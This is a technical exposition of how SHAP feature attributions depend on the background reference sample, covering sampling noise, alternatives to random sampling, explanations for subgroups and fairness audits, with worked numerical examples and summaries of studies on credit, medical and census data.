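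When the sample contains no applicant who has been bankrupt, all 100 comparisons give 0. The estimated standard error is then also 0, so the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the correct value. A sample needs 299 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least one such applicant. A category containing only one person in 1,000 is missing from 90% of samples of 100.

Half a point will seldom change anyone's main reason. A rare category matters more when the model deducts more points for it, or when the category changes how other features affect the score.

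### Measurements on hospital data

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the noise in explanations of a neural network that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. They drew 100 random background samples of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each sample to explain the same 13,476 hospital admissions.

Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, with a median of 13. The formula for linear models predicts a factor of 10.

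The ranking of features over all patients became more stable too, but it still varied between runs. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and checked whether the same features appeared in the same quarter. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, average agreement rose from 0.87 with 100 background rows to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, which requires neighboring features to appear in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Explaining more patients would not have removed this variation, because the software compared every patient in a run with the same background rows.

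The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle ones, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. Part of this difference comes from how stability was measured, because a feature can move up or down out of a middle quarter but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

### The explanation multiplicity study

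Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied a wider range of models and data. By explanation multiplicity they mean that several valid but substantially different explanations exist for one decision. They used four datasets:

- German Credit, with 988 loan applicants and 16 features
- Diabetes, with 392 patients and 8 features
- ACS Income, with 45,960 people from a US census survey and 8 features
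- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features, where 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind on payments

The researchers trained three tree-based models (a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer) on each dataset. The main experiments used 100 background rows.

Training a model and explaining its predictions both involve random choices, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. In one set of runs, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and changed only the explainer's seed. Five seeds gave five explanations of each test case, which made ten pairs to compare.

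They compared the explanations in each pair using three measures. The first is the ordinary distance between the two lists of attributions, and the second is the number of features that appear in both top threes. The third, rank-biased overlap, compares the full rankings and gives more weight to the highest-ranked features.

To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random explanations. For the distance, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, with most of it going to the top third. For the rankings, they randomly reordered a common list, with small changes more likely than large ones. They tried several settings for each simulation and used the lowest average as the threshold.

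With the FT-Transformer and random background samples, the two top-three feature lists differed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Yet the distance exceeded its threshold in 0% of comparisons on every dataset, after rounding. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, because a small change in attributions can reorder nearly tied features.

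The contrast partly reflects the thresholds. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that replacing a single feature exceeded it. For distances on Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. Explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation based on all the training data, so ordinary sampling noise could hardly have exceeded that threshold. The changes in the rankings are therefore more informative than the 0% for distances.

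Some changes in a top three only swap the third and fourth features, which many readers would not mind. Hwang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the leading feature changed, again with the FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Background rows | Two runs disagree | Five runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Random | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| German Credit | Compressed | 4.9% | 10.1% |
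| Diabetes | Random | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes | Compressed | 7.3% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Compressed | 32.0% | 62.0% |

The compressed samples come from a method that selects representative rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the main reason for a typical borrower's score depended on the random draw, even though the model and the borrower's data stayed the same. This rarely happened on the two smaller datasets.

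On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than changing the explainer's seed did, while on the two large datasets the explainer's seed mattered more. This is plausible because random choices in training have more influence when there are few training rows, and a background sample of 100 rows covers nearly a third of the 313 training rows in the diabetes data. A larger background sample cannot remove disagreement between two models that work differently.

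### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more when the model was uncertain (predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than when it was confident (above 0.9 or below 0.1). But the rankings for confident predictions also changed, and on Give Me Some Credit they changed more than those for uncertain predictions with several kinds of model.

A likely reason is that few of these borrowers fall seriously behind, so a confident prediction that someone will pay is close to the average prediction. That can leave only a small total to divide among ten features, so small errors can change their ranking.

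Confident predictions of default can also have unstable explanations. A model trained on German Credit gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. This applicant was unusual, since for the median applicant in the same data, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

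### Noise from other sources

The results don't completely isolate the effect of the background sample. Hwang and colleagues mainly used Kernel SHAP, which may also sample the sets of known features, and its seed setting does not control all of that randomness, so two runs can differ in more than their background rows.

This matters least for the three datasets with at most ten features, since the software had enough evaluations to cover every possible set. The high rate of disagreement on Give Me Some Credit therefore probably comes from the background rows. German Credit's 16 features have 65,536 possible sets, but the software was limited to 1,024 evaluations. When all 790 training rows served as the background, about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks still disagreed on the top three features.

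Rankings were even less stable in a test on heart recordings with 278 features, where the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons and the top three in 78% to 84%. Rankings also varied with conditional filling. On the diabetes data, the top three differed between two runs in 16% of comparisons with conditional filling and 23% with marginal filling, though the two methods also used different sampling settings.

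The study is also limited by its use of only five seeds and one split of each dataset into training and test data. The thresholds depend on assumptions about what random explanations look like, so checking whether a result exceeds one is not a statistical test. The counts of changed leading features avoid this problem because they use no threshold.

### Larger samples

The simplest remedy is to use more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero.

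Averaging several explanations has a similar effect. If the software evaluates every set of known features, the average of five explanations with 100 rows each is identical to one explanation with all 500 rows. An analyst can also calculate how many rows a ranking needs. In the example with income and credit history, the 1-point gap exceeds the 95% margin of error only with at least about 1,100 rows.

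Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, but this matters less for a single refusal letter than for a large study. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) needed about 30 minutes on a personal computer to explain some 9,000 cases with 128 background rows. Explanations based on the full data took around 60 times as long, or about 12 seconds per case. That is fast enough for a lender preparing a refusal letter but too slow for a payment-screening system.

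### Stratified and balanced samples

Stratified sampling fixes how many rows come from each part of the reference group. In the bankruptcy example, the software could always draw one row from the 1% who have been bankrupt and 99 from everyone else. Every run would then give the correct attribution of +0.5. Hwang and colleagues tried stratified sampling by dividing the training data into fifths by predicted probability and drawing 20 rows from each. This keeps the population's proportions, but rankings on Give Me Some Credit still changed between runs.

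Changing the proportions also changes the reference group. If half the background rows came from applicants who have been bankrupt, someone without a bankruptcy would get +25 points for not having one instead of +0.5, and adding more rows in the same proportions would not bring the two numbers closer together.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) propose this kind of change for medical data in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They used the same hospital database as Yuan and colleagues, in which 8.8% of patients died, and built a background sample in which half the patients had died. Heart rate and lactate moved up the ranking, while creatinine and temperature moved down. Several patients whose attributions had not fitted the general trend no longer stood out.

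They then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked features and measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. With three features, balancing both the background and the explained group raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.747. With nine features, both rankings gave an AUC of 0.812.

Liu and colleagues conclude that balancing reduces noise, but they report only one ranking for each setting, and Yuan and colleagues had found that simply redrawing the sample can reorder features in these data. Balancing also changes the correct answer. If the patients who died were on average 10 years older than the survivors, raising their share of the reference sample from 8.8% to 50% would raise its average age by about 4 years. A doctor may want to compare patients with a balanced group, but should choose it because it suits the question,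 not to reduce sampling error.

### Compression

Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning to choose a small set of real rows that resembles the full dataset. The algorithm searches for rows on which the averages of many smooth functions are as close as possible to their averages over all the data, so it can match the spreads of features and the relationships between them as well as their means. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 takes less than a second.

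Across five datasets and four ways of estimating explanations, kernel thinning reduced the average error by 20% to 45% compared with random samples of the same size. The errors also varied about half as much between runs. An analyst would need 2.8 times as many rows to reduce the error by 40% with random sampling. But the algorithm works with distances between rows, so an analyst has to decide how to turn categories such as occupation into numbers.

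Hwang and colleagues tested the same method, which produced the compressed samples in the table, and found smaller benefits. It reduced disagreement about the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit but not on the two smaller datasets. Even a large reduction in error can leave close rankings unstable. In the example with income and credit history, reducing the error by 40% would lower the chance that two runs disagree about the main reason from 40% to 27%.

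### Why k-means is steady but less accurate

K-means groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. Baniecki and colleagues quote a SHAP software warning that suggests this summary as an alternative to random sampling for large backgrounds. The results change little between runs because each average combines many rows and different random starting points often lead to similar clusters.

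For a linear model, the summary can even be exact. The cluster averages, weighted by cluster size, have the same overall average as the full data, and that average is the only property of the background data that affects a linear model's attributions.

For other models, k-means can bias attributions because it removes the variation within each cluster. Suppose the output is the square of one normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output over the full data is 1. K-means groups rows by all their features, so this feature may still have a variance of 0.4 within the clusters. The cluster averages then have a variance of only 0.6, so the average output over them is 0.6 and the attribution is too high by 0.4 in every run. With 100 random rows, the attribution would change from run to run, but its typical error would be only 0.14.

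Rounding can add to the problem. In the software that Hwang and colleagues used, k-means rounds each value in a cluster average to the nearest value in the data. If 5 people in a cluster of 100 have one late payment and the others have none, the average of 0.05 becomes 0, and late payments disappear from that part of the reference.

Hwang and colleagues measured such errors on Give Me Some Credit by comparing each explanation with one based on all the training data. The average difference was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with compression and 6% with random samples. The decision tree results are the clearest evidence because some of the neural networks gave slightly different outputs between the compared runs.

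The k-means attributions are correct for the summary itself. But a lender that wants to compare people with all its applicants will get nearly the same wrong attributions each time, so repeated runs won't reveal the error.

### Fixed and similar backgrounds

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation reproducible but does not remove the sampling error. It also lets a provider try several seeds and keep the one it likes best. A deterministic rule for choosing rows, such as Hentschel's selection of cases with neutral predictions, removes the random draw but changes the reference group.

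*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) tests background rows that resemble the case being explained. On a medical clinic's data, these rows reduced the variation in Kernel SHAP's attributions by 36% compared with random rows. On a retail store's data, only one of the explanation methods showed a statistically significant reduction.

Background rows similar to the explained case reduce noise because they differ less from one another. But their similarity to the case also makes the attributions smaller. If the gaps between the features' attributions shrink as much as the noise does, the ranking is no more stable than before.

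Grouping features may also make attributions more stable when the background changes. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, took one case from each of four time-series datasets and changed the background ten times. Attributions to groups of related measurements over a period of time stayed more similar than Kernel SHAP's. They tested only one case per dataset, so it is unclear how well the result generalizes, and they measured the overall similarity of the attributions, not whether the features kept the same order.

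Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs, including each feature's range of ranks and how often it reached the top three. For the applicant with a 94% predicted risk, savings, checking account status, loan amount and credit history each reached the top three in three of the five runs. A letter that gave three reasons from a single run would have left out at least one of these four features.

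## Explanations for subgroups

A bank that wants to explain its model's decisions about women could do three quite different things:

- It could compare each woman only with other women, which restricts the reference group.
- It could average the attributions of women only, which restricts the explained group, while still comparing them with applicants of both sexes.
- It could check whether its explanations describe the model as accurately for women as for men.

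The results can point in opposite directions, so "an explanation for women" is ambiguous until the bank says what it did.

### Comparing women only with women

Suppose a lender's score subtracts 6 points for women and adds 4 points for each unit of income. Half the applicants are women. The average income is 4 units for women, 6 for men and 5 overall, and we want to explain the score of a woman with an income of 4. In a linear model, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between her value and the reference average:

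| Reference group | Sex | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −6 × (1 − 0.5) = −3 | 4 × (4 − 5) = −4 | −7 |
| Women | −6 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 4 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 0 |
| Men | −6 × (1 − 0) = −6 | 4 × (4 − 6) = −8 | −14 |

When the reference group is women, sex would get an attribution of zero even if the penalty were 600 points, because every reference row has the same sex as the applicant. This is true for any model, with either marginal or conditional filling.

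Giving each sex its own reference group can make the lender look biased against men. A man with an income of 4 scores 6 points more than this woman. Compared with other men, he gets 0 for sex and −8 for income. If the lender refuses both applicants, it will cite low income in his letter but have no reason to give in hers. Someone who read both letters might conclude that the lender holds men to a higher standard on income.

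Comparing people within a group is still right when the question is about differences within the group. A woman may want to know why she scored lower than other women, and a doctor may want to know whether a blood value is unusual for a woman. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict footballers' market values and explained its prediction for the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose rating for goalkeeping reflexes was 82. Compared with all players, his reflexes raised his predicted value more than any other feature, but most footballers are not goalkeepers and have poor goalkeeping reflexes. The contribution was smaller but still positive compared with other goalkeepers, and negative compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. He could learn only from the last comparison that better reflexes could make him more valuable.

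The woman in the example has the average income for women, so her total of −14 in the comparison with men is also the difference between the lender's average scores for women and men. The attributions divide this gap into 6 points from the penalty and 8 from women's lower incomes. For other models, an analyst can explain every woman against the men and average the signed attributions, which again add up to the gap in average scores. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Lundberg proposed in 2020 dividing a fairness measure among a model's inputs this way to test for demographic parity, the requirement that a model give favorable predictions equally often to each group.

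### Averages that hide a minority

Even with a fixed reference group, a feature's mean absolute attribution depends on which applicants we average over. If a feature has an attribution of 10 for 5% of applicants and 0 for the rest, its mean absolute attribution is only 0.5. If those 5% all belong to a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the mean is 5 inside the group and 0 outside it, but an analyst who averages over all applicants will not see this difference.

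The size of a minority also affects how important membership in it appears. In the sex and income example, let $p$ be the share of applicants who are women. With all applicants as the reference, each woman gets $-6(1-p)$ for sex and each man gets $+6p$. The mean absolute attribution is therefore

$$p \cdot 6(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 6p = 12\,p\,(1-p)$$

The mean absolute attribution for sex is 3 when half the applicants are women, 1.08 when a tenth are, and 0.12 when one in a hundred is, although the penalty is 6 points in every case. As women become rarer, each woman's attribution gets closer to the full −6, but sex falls in the overall ranking of features.

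Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define a different kind of importance within a subpopulation. They don't ask what moves one particular model's output. They ask how much a feature improves the best possible prediction of the outcome. For a subpopulation $A$ and $p$ features, the importance of feature $j$ is

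$$\psi_j(A) = \sum_{s \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|s|}^{-1}\bigl[V(f_{s\cup j}, P_A) - V(f_s, P_A)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $f_s$ is the best predictor that uses only the features in $s$. $V$ is a measure of predictive success, such as accuracy, and $P_A$ is the distribution of cases within the subpopulation. The weights are the same as in the ordinary Shapley value.

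An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork in 2015 shows what this measures. Schools steer bright students in the majority towards finance and bright students in a minority towards mathematics. Suppose the minority is a tenth of all students, half of each group is bright, all bright students study the subject they are steered towards, and everyone else studies the other subject. A predictor of which students are bright is right half the time if it uses no features or only the student's group. The best predictor that uses only the field of study picks the finance students, so it is always right about the majority and always wrong about the minority. The best predictor that uses both features is always right.

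| Explained group | Importance of field of study | Importance of group |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 45 points | 5 points |
| Majority | 50 points | 0 points |
| Minority | 0 points | 50 points |

Within the minority, knowing the field of study lowers accuracy by 50 points if it comes first and raises it by 50 if the group is already known, so its average contribution is 0. This happens because the formula, as written, evaluates predictors that are best for the whole population. If we instead found the best predictors for the minority alone, the field would get all 50 points, so the zero doesn't mean that the field is uninformative for the minority.

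This measure suits a hospital deciding which data to collect, but it can't explain a lender's score, because the lender's model may be far from the best possible one. Williamson and Feng also warn that uncertainty grows as the subpopulation shrinks. They consider valid statistical inference for a single person difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Searching for groups with unusual attributions

Averaging by group only helps if the analyst knows which groups to look at. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for them automatically. Their main measure is the difference between a feature's average attribution in a group and its average over the whole dataset. For a group $g$ and $n$ people in total, it is

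$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{k \in g}\phi_j(x^{(k)}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_j(x^{(k)})\right|$$

They define the disparity as the expected value of this difference over random datasets. Their definition also allows partial membership, so a person with parents of different races can count half towards each group.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a group such as older unmarried women, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Chang and colleagues prove that a general version of the search is NP-hard. In practice, they give each sensitive attribute, such as race, age or marital status, a weight, and a person belongs to the group if the weighted sum is high enough. The search for a given feature works roughly like this:

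1. Compute the feature's attribution for every person.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts these attributions from the sensitive attributes, and put the people with high predictions in the group.
3. If the group is too large or too small, adjust a charge for each member and form the group again.
4. After many rounds, keep the group of an allowed size with the largest disparity. Then repeat the search for unusually low attributions.

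The allowed subgroup sizes ran from 1% to 25% of the data, divided into narrow ranges. Within each range, maximizing the sum of the attributions is nearly the same as maximizing their average, and the sum is much easier to optimize.

They used four datasets: 395 pupils at Portuguese schools, 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data on reoffending, 30,488 customers whom a bank had contacted about opening an account, and 50,008 people in Michigan from a US census survey. They measured importance with SHAP, LIME, gradients and linear regression coefficients, and calculated the disparities on data that the search had not used. These are the largest disparities they found with SHAP:

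| Prediction | Feature | Average, everyone | Average, group | Group's share | Main attributes defining the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grade | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% | Parents' status, urban home |
| Reoffending within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% | Asian-American |
| COMPAS risk score | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% | Black, Asian-American |
| Opening a bank account | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% | Marital status |
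| Income over $50,000 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% | Asian-American |

The last column lists the attributes with the largest weights, including attributes that count against membership. For instance, one high-disparity group in the reoffending data consisted mainly of young people who were not Asian. The group of pupils has only about four members, which is 2% of the half of the data used for testing.

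In about half the cases, combining attributes led to a larger disparity than any single attribute did. In the others, searching over single attributes would have done about as well.

The ratios between these averages are much less informative than the differences. Using LIME on the census data, Chang and colleagues report that age was on average 225 times more important for one group than for everyone. The rounded averages in their table, −0.11 and −0.0007, give a ratio of about 157. Neither ratio means much, because positive and negative attributions largely cancel over the whole population, so the denominator is close to zero.

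A large disparity also doesn't mean that the model treats the feature differently in the group. In the sex and income example, women's average attribution for income is −4 with all applicants as the reference, and the average over everyone is 0. The disparity is 4 for income but only 3 for sex, even though the model rewards each unit of income equally for both sexes and penalizes women directly. The income disparity arises entirely because women earn less. The Euribor rate is an even clearer case because it is a market interest rate, not a fact about a customer. Part of its disparity could reflect when the bank called people.

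Signed averages can also miss a real difference in treatment. To test their method, Chang and colleagues created artificial data in which one feature had 50 times its usual effect on the outcome for older Hispanic people. The search found the largest disparities for being Hispanic (27.1) and for age (10.6). The altered feature came third, with 1.8, probably because some people in the group had high values of it and others had low ones, so their attributions mostly cancelled out. Averaging absolute values would probably have shown the difference more clearly.

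### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation can also describe the model poorly for some people. LIME's simple linear model, for example, may match the original model less closely for one group than for another. The usual measure of this match is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the simple model makes the same decision as the original. Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity is much lower for a small group. If it is 97% for 90% of people and 77% for the rest, the average is still 95%.

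Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, were among the first to measure such gaps. They took the fidelity over all cases and subtracted the fidelity for the worst-served group:

$$\Delta = \max_g\,\bigl(F_{\text{all}} - F_g\bigr)$$

They tested LIME on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. When the original model was a neural network, the gap was 21.4 percentage points for the worst-served racial group among the law students, but less than 1 point for the intensive-care and reoffending data. When the original model was a logistic regression, the gap was at most 2 points on any dataset, probably because a linear explanation fits a nearly linear model well.

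The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. In the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. Since about two thirds of the people in the data are men, these figures imply that the explanations were worse for men.

SHAP had no gaps between subgroups when it used every feature, because its attributions plus the average output always equal the model's output, even with a badly chosen reference. The lack of gaps therefore doesn't mean its explanations are equally good for everyone. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to a subset of the features, as people often do to keep them readable, SHAP had gaps too.

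Fidelity gaps matter to anyone who judges a model's fairness by its explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when an explanation approximates a model, the gap it shows between two groups' rates of favorable decisions differs from the model's actual gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the approximation is 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, the approval rates will appear to be 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

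They also tried to close the fidelity gaps by fitting LIME twice, with more weight the second time on the cases it had got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but didn't eliminate them. When they trained new models and explanations for the intensive-care data on ten features that revealed little about a patient's sex, the gaps fell to at most 0.6 points.

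*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later looked for the causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one property of the data at a time. Removing part of one group's range of values from the training data led to fidelity gaps of up to 4.5 points. Reducing one group's share of the training data from 50% to 5% led to gaps of at most 1.6 points, and leaving out a relevant feature had a similarly small effect.

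By far the largest gaps appeared when a feature was related to the outcome differently in the two groups. The gap then reached 27.6 points for one neural network and 5.9 for another. The two networks differed only in whether they received group membership as an input. For logistic regression, the gap stayed below 1 point. If a complicated model has learned different patterns for different groups, collecting more data from an underrepresented group may therefore do little to make explanations for that group more faithful to the model.

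Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to text. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and compared the explanations for male and female inputs on seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% showed one of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

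Some of their data consisted of pairs of sentences identical except for words such as "he" and "she". The differences persisted when they trained two of the models from scratch on these balanced pairs alone, and they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the models' task on these pairs was to identify the gender. A model can learn to look for female words and answer "male" whenever it finds none. It would then treat the two kinds of sentence differently despite the balanced data, so accurate explanations would differ too. Dhaini and colleagues found that the methods often favored the same gender on a given model, and inferred that the model largely determines the direction of the gap.

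### When the population changes

The makeup of a reference group can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a bank may attract different customers from one year to the next. Woźnica and colleagues show how this can reverse an explanation, using a credit score equal to 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. Customers who default have average wages of 25 and savings of 40, while those who repay average 75 and 60. (The paper lists savings before wages, but its results only make sense with wages first.) The customer to explain has wages of 40 and savings of 35.

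Woźnica and colleagues don't give the share of customers who repay, but the attributions are easy to calculate for any share:

| Reference group | Wages | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, if 20% repay | +8.3 | −6.0 |
| All customers, if 40% repay | −8.3 | −8.7 |
| Only customers who repay | −58.3 | −16.7 |

If more customers start to repay, this customer's wages turn from an advantage into a disadvantage, even though the model and the customer's finances haven't changed. The attribution changes sign when 30% of customers repay, because average wages are then exactly 40.

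They found a similar reversal in a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. For one borrower who had defaulted, the attribution for the share of available credit in use had one sign when the reference was all borrowers or those who had repaid, and the opposite sign when it was those who had defaulted.

Checking each feature separately may not reveal that the reference data have changed. Woźnica and colleagues altered a dataset on heart disease and compared partial dependence plots, which show a model's average prediction as one feature varies. The predicted risk clearly rose with the feature in the original data, but this trend disappeared in the altered data, even though the distribution of each feature looked almost the same.

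A bank may also want to explain a change in its model's average prediction. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method that attributes such a change to subgroups becoming more or less common. The players in the Shapley calculation are conditional probabilities rather than features. For the bank, they might include the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000.

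Suppose a model approves 20% of applicants without a job, 50% of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000 and 90% of those who earn more. Last year 60% of applicants had a job, and half of those earned less than $50,000. This year 80% have a job, and only a quarter of those earn less than $50,000. The approval rate rises from 50% to 68%:

- If employment changes first, the rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the change in incomes then adds 8 points.
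- If incomes change first, the rate rises from 50% to 56%, and the change in employment then adds 12 points.

Averaging over the two orders attributes 11 points to employment and 7 to incomes. Conditional probabilities have the advantage that each can change while the others stay the same. The shares of the three kinds of applicant must add up to 100%, so changing one would force an arbitrary change in the others.

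The subgroups come from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the model is itself a single tree, these probabilities explain the whole change. Otherwise, part of the change can remain unexplained, because the model's average prediction within the tree's final subgroups may also change. For a collection of trees, Bewley and colleagues analyze each tree separately and choose the one that leaves the least unexplained. For other models, they fit a tree designed to keep the unexplained part small.

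In tests on 250 differences between US states and years in census data, the method left an average of less than 6% of the change unexplained for each of four kinds of model. In a 100-tree model of breast cancer, the average predicted probability of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree.

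A small remainder doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The method treats all changes within the final subgroups as a single factor, so a rise in one subgroup can cancel a fall in another. Choosing the best of 100 trees makes such chance cancellation more likely. Another tree with a small remainder might also give different subgroups.

The same calculation can compare two groups at one point in time. Bewley and colleagues used it to explain why a model predicted house prices about $60,000 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. They attributed over half of the difference to two facts. More of the houses in high-income areas had more than six rooms, and fewer of these large houses had more than one bedroom. A regulator could compare male and female applicants in this way, but would learn only which differences between the groups affect the model's predictions, not whether they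 should.

### Attribution gaps and discrimination

In the sex and income example, sex has an attribution of −6 in the comparison with men. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, since the model scores a woman 6 points lower than a man with the same income. Anyone who can run the model can confirm this without an attribution by changing only the recorded sex. The −8 for income is harder to interpret. It shows that women's lower incomes reduce their scores, but whether this is unfair depends on how well income predicts repayment and on why women earn less.

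Equal average attributions don't show that a model treats subgroups equally either. Suppose a model adds 4 points for men, and subtracts 4 for women, for each unit of income above the average. Half the applicants are women, and men and women have the same income distribution. With all applicants as the reference, a man who earns one unit more than average gets +2 for income, and a woman with the same income gets −2. Both groups' average income equals the overall average, so the mean signed attribution is 0 for each. The mean absolute attribution is also the same for both. Only a comparison of men and women with the same income reveals the difference.

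Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, build this comparison into their definition of a fair explanation. Among people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task, explanations should not depend on a protected attribute such as sex. In their example, the model penalizes one loan applicant more heavily for debt and rewards another more for income, although the two differ only in their group. Comparing approval rates would not detect this difference because both applicants are accepted.

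The definition leaves open which features are relevant to the task, and the result still depends on the reference. With all applicants as the reference, a man and a woman with an income of 4 both get −4 for income, but he gets +3 for sex and she gets −3. With a separate reference group for each sex, their explanations differ for income instead, even though the model uses income the same way for both.

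Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post hoc explanation method can certify that a model is fair, and that fair explanations are not the same as a fair model. Frye and colleagues' work supports this caution, because they trained a network to give sex an attribution of zero while keeping nearly all its earlier predictions. But post hoc methods may still find problems worth investigating.

How often it does so is less clear. Chang and colleagues compared error rates in their high-disparity groups with those in the whole population. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 40 points higher in the group they found with SHAP, but 7 points lower in the one they found with LIME. When they searched directly for groups with unusual false positive rates, the largest SHAP disparity was only 0.06, compared with 0.40 when they searched for high disparity. An auditor concerned about false positives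 should therefore measure them directly. Chang and colleagues do not claim that a large disparity proves unfairness, and they recommend their method as a way to decide where to look.

In one of their examples, the number of prior offenses was much more important than usual for predicting reoffending in one group. This group made up about 9% of the COMPAS training data and was mostly Native American and African American men. The model was about 1% less accurate for them than overall. A separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the police may treat these men differently, which could distort both the recorded priors and the recorded reoffending. Attributions can't show whether this happened, because they are computed from the recorded data. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the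 model could give people with the same record the same score and still overestimate that group's risk.

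## Testing differences when subgroups are small

Chang and colleagues found unusually negative attributions for absences in one group of pupils, but that group had only about four members in the test data. Before looking for a cause, a school would want to know whether another four such pupils would show a similar difference.

### What an interval covers

Four things can make an average attribution come out differently the next time someone calculates it:

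- **The Shapley approximation.** With many features, the software samples some of the possible feature sets, and another run samples others.
- **The reference sample.** Another draw of background rows changes the comparison.
- **The people explained.** Another 20 applicants from the same group would have different incomes and debts.
- **The trained model.** Another training sample or random seed would produce a different model.

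*φ-Table* (2025), which proposes a statistical summary of SHAP results, gives a similar list. More computing time reduces the approximation error, and more background rows reduce the error from the reference sample, but the uncertainty from sampling the people being explained shrinks only when more people are included.

If the errors are independent, their variances add up. Suppose the typical errors are 1.1 from the people explained, 0.5 from the reference sample and 1.5 from the trained model. The total is √(1.1² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.9. A 95% interval that covers only the choice of people would extend about 2.2 in each direction, but one that covers all three would extend 3.8. Which interval is right depends on the claim:

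| Claim | What the interval should cover |
|---|---|
| This model gave these 20 applicants an average of −4 for income | Approximation, reference sample |
| This model gives applicants like these an average of −4 | Also the people explained |
| Models trained in this way give such applicants an average of −4 | Also the trained model |
| Income helps to predict default among such applicants | Error in estimating a different quantity, which does not depend on any one model |

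A regulator who asks how a bank treated 20 actual applicants therefore doesn't need to allow for uncertainty about other applicants. With enough computing time and the full reference data, the average attribution for those 20 can be calculated exactly.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) warns that intervals for one fixed model are too narrow for conclusions about the process that produced the data. As a remedy, it describes training several models on different samples and basing the interval on how much their explanations vary. With five models, the interval extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2. The training samples usually overlap, which makes the models look more alike than they should. The standard correction for this relies on strong assumptions that often fail.

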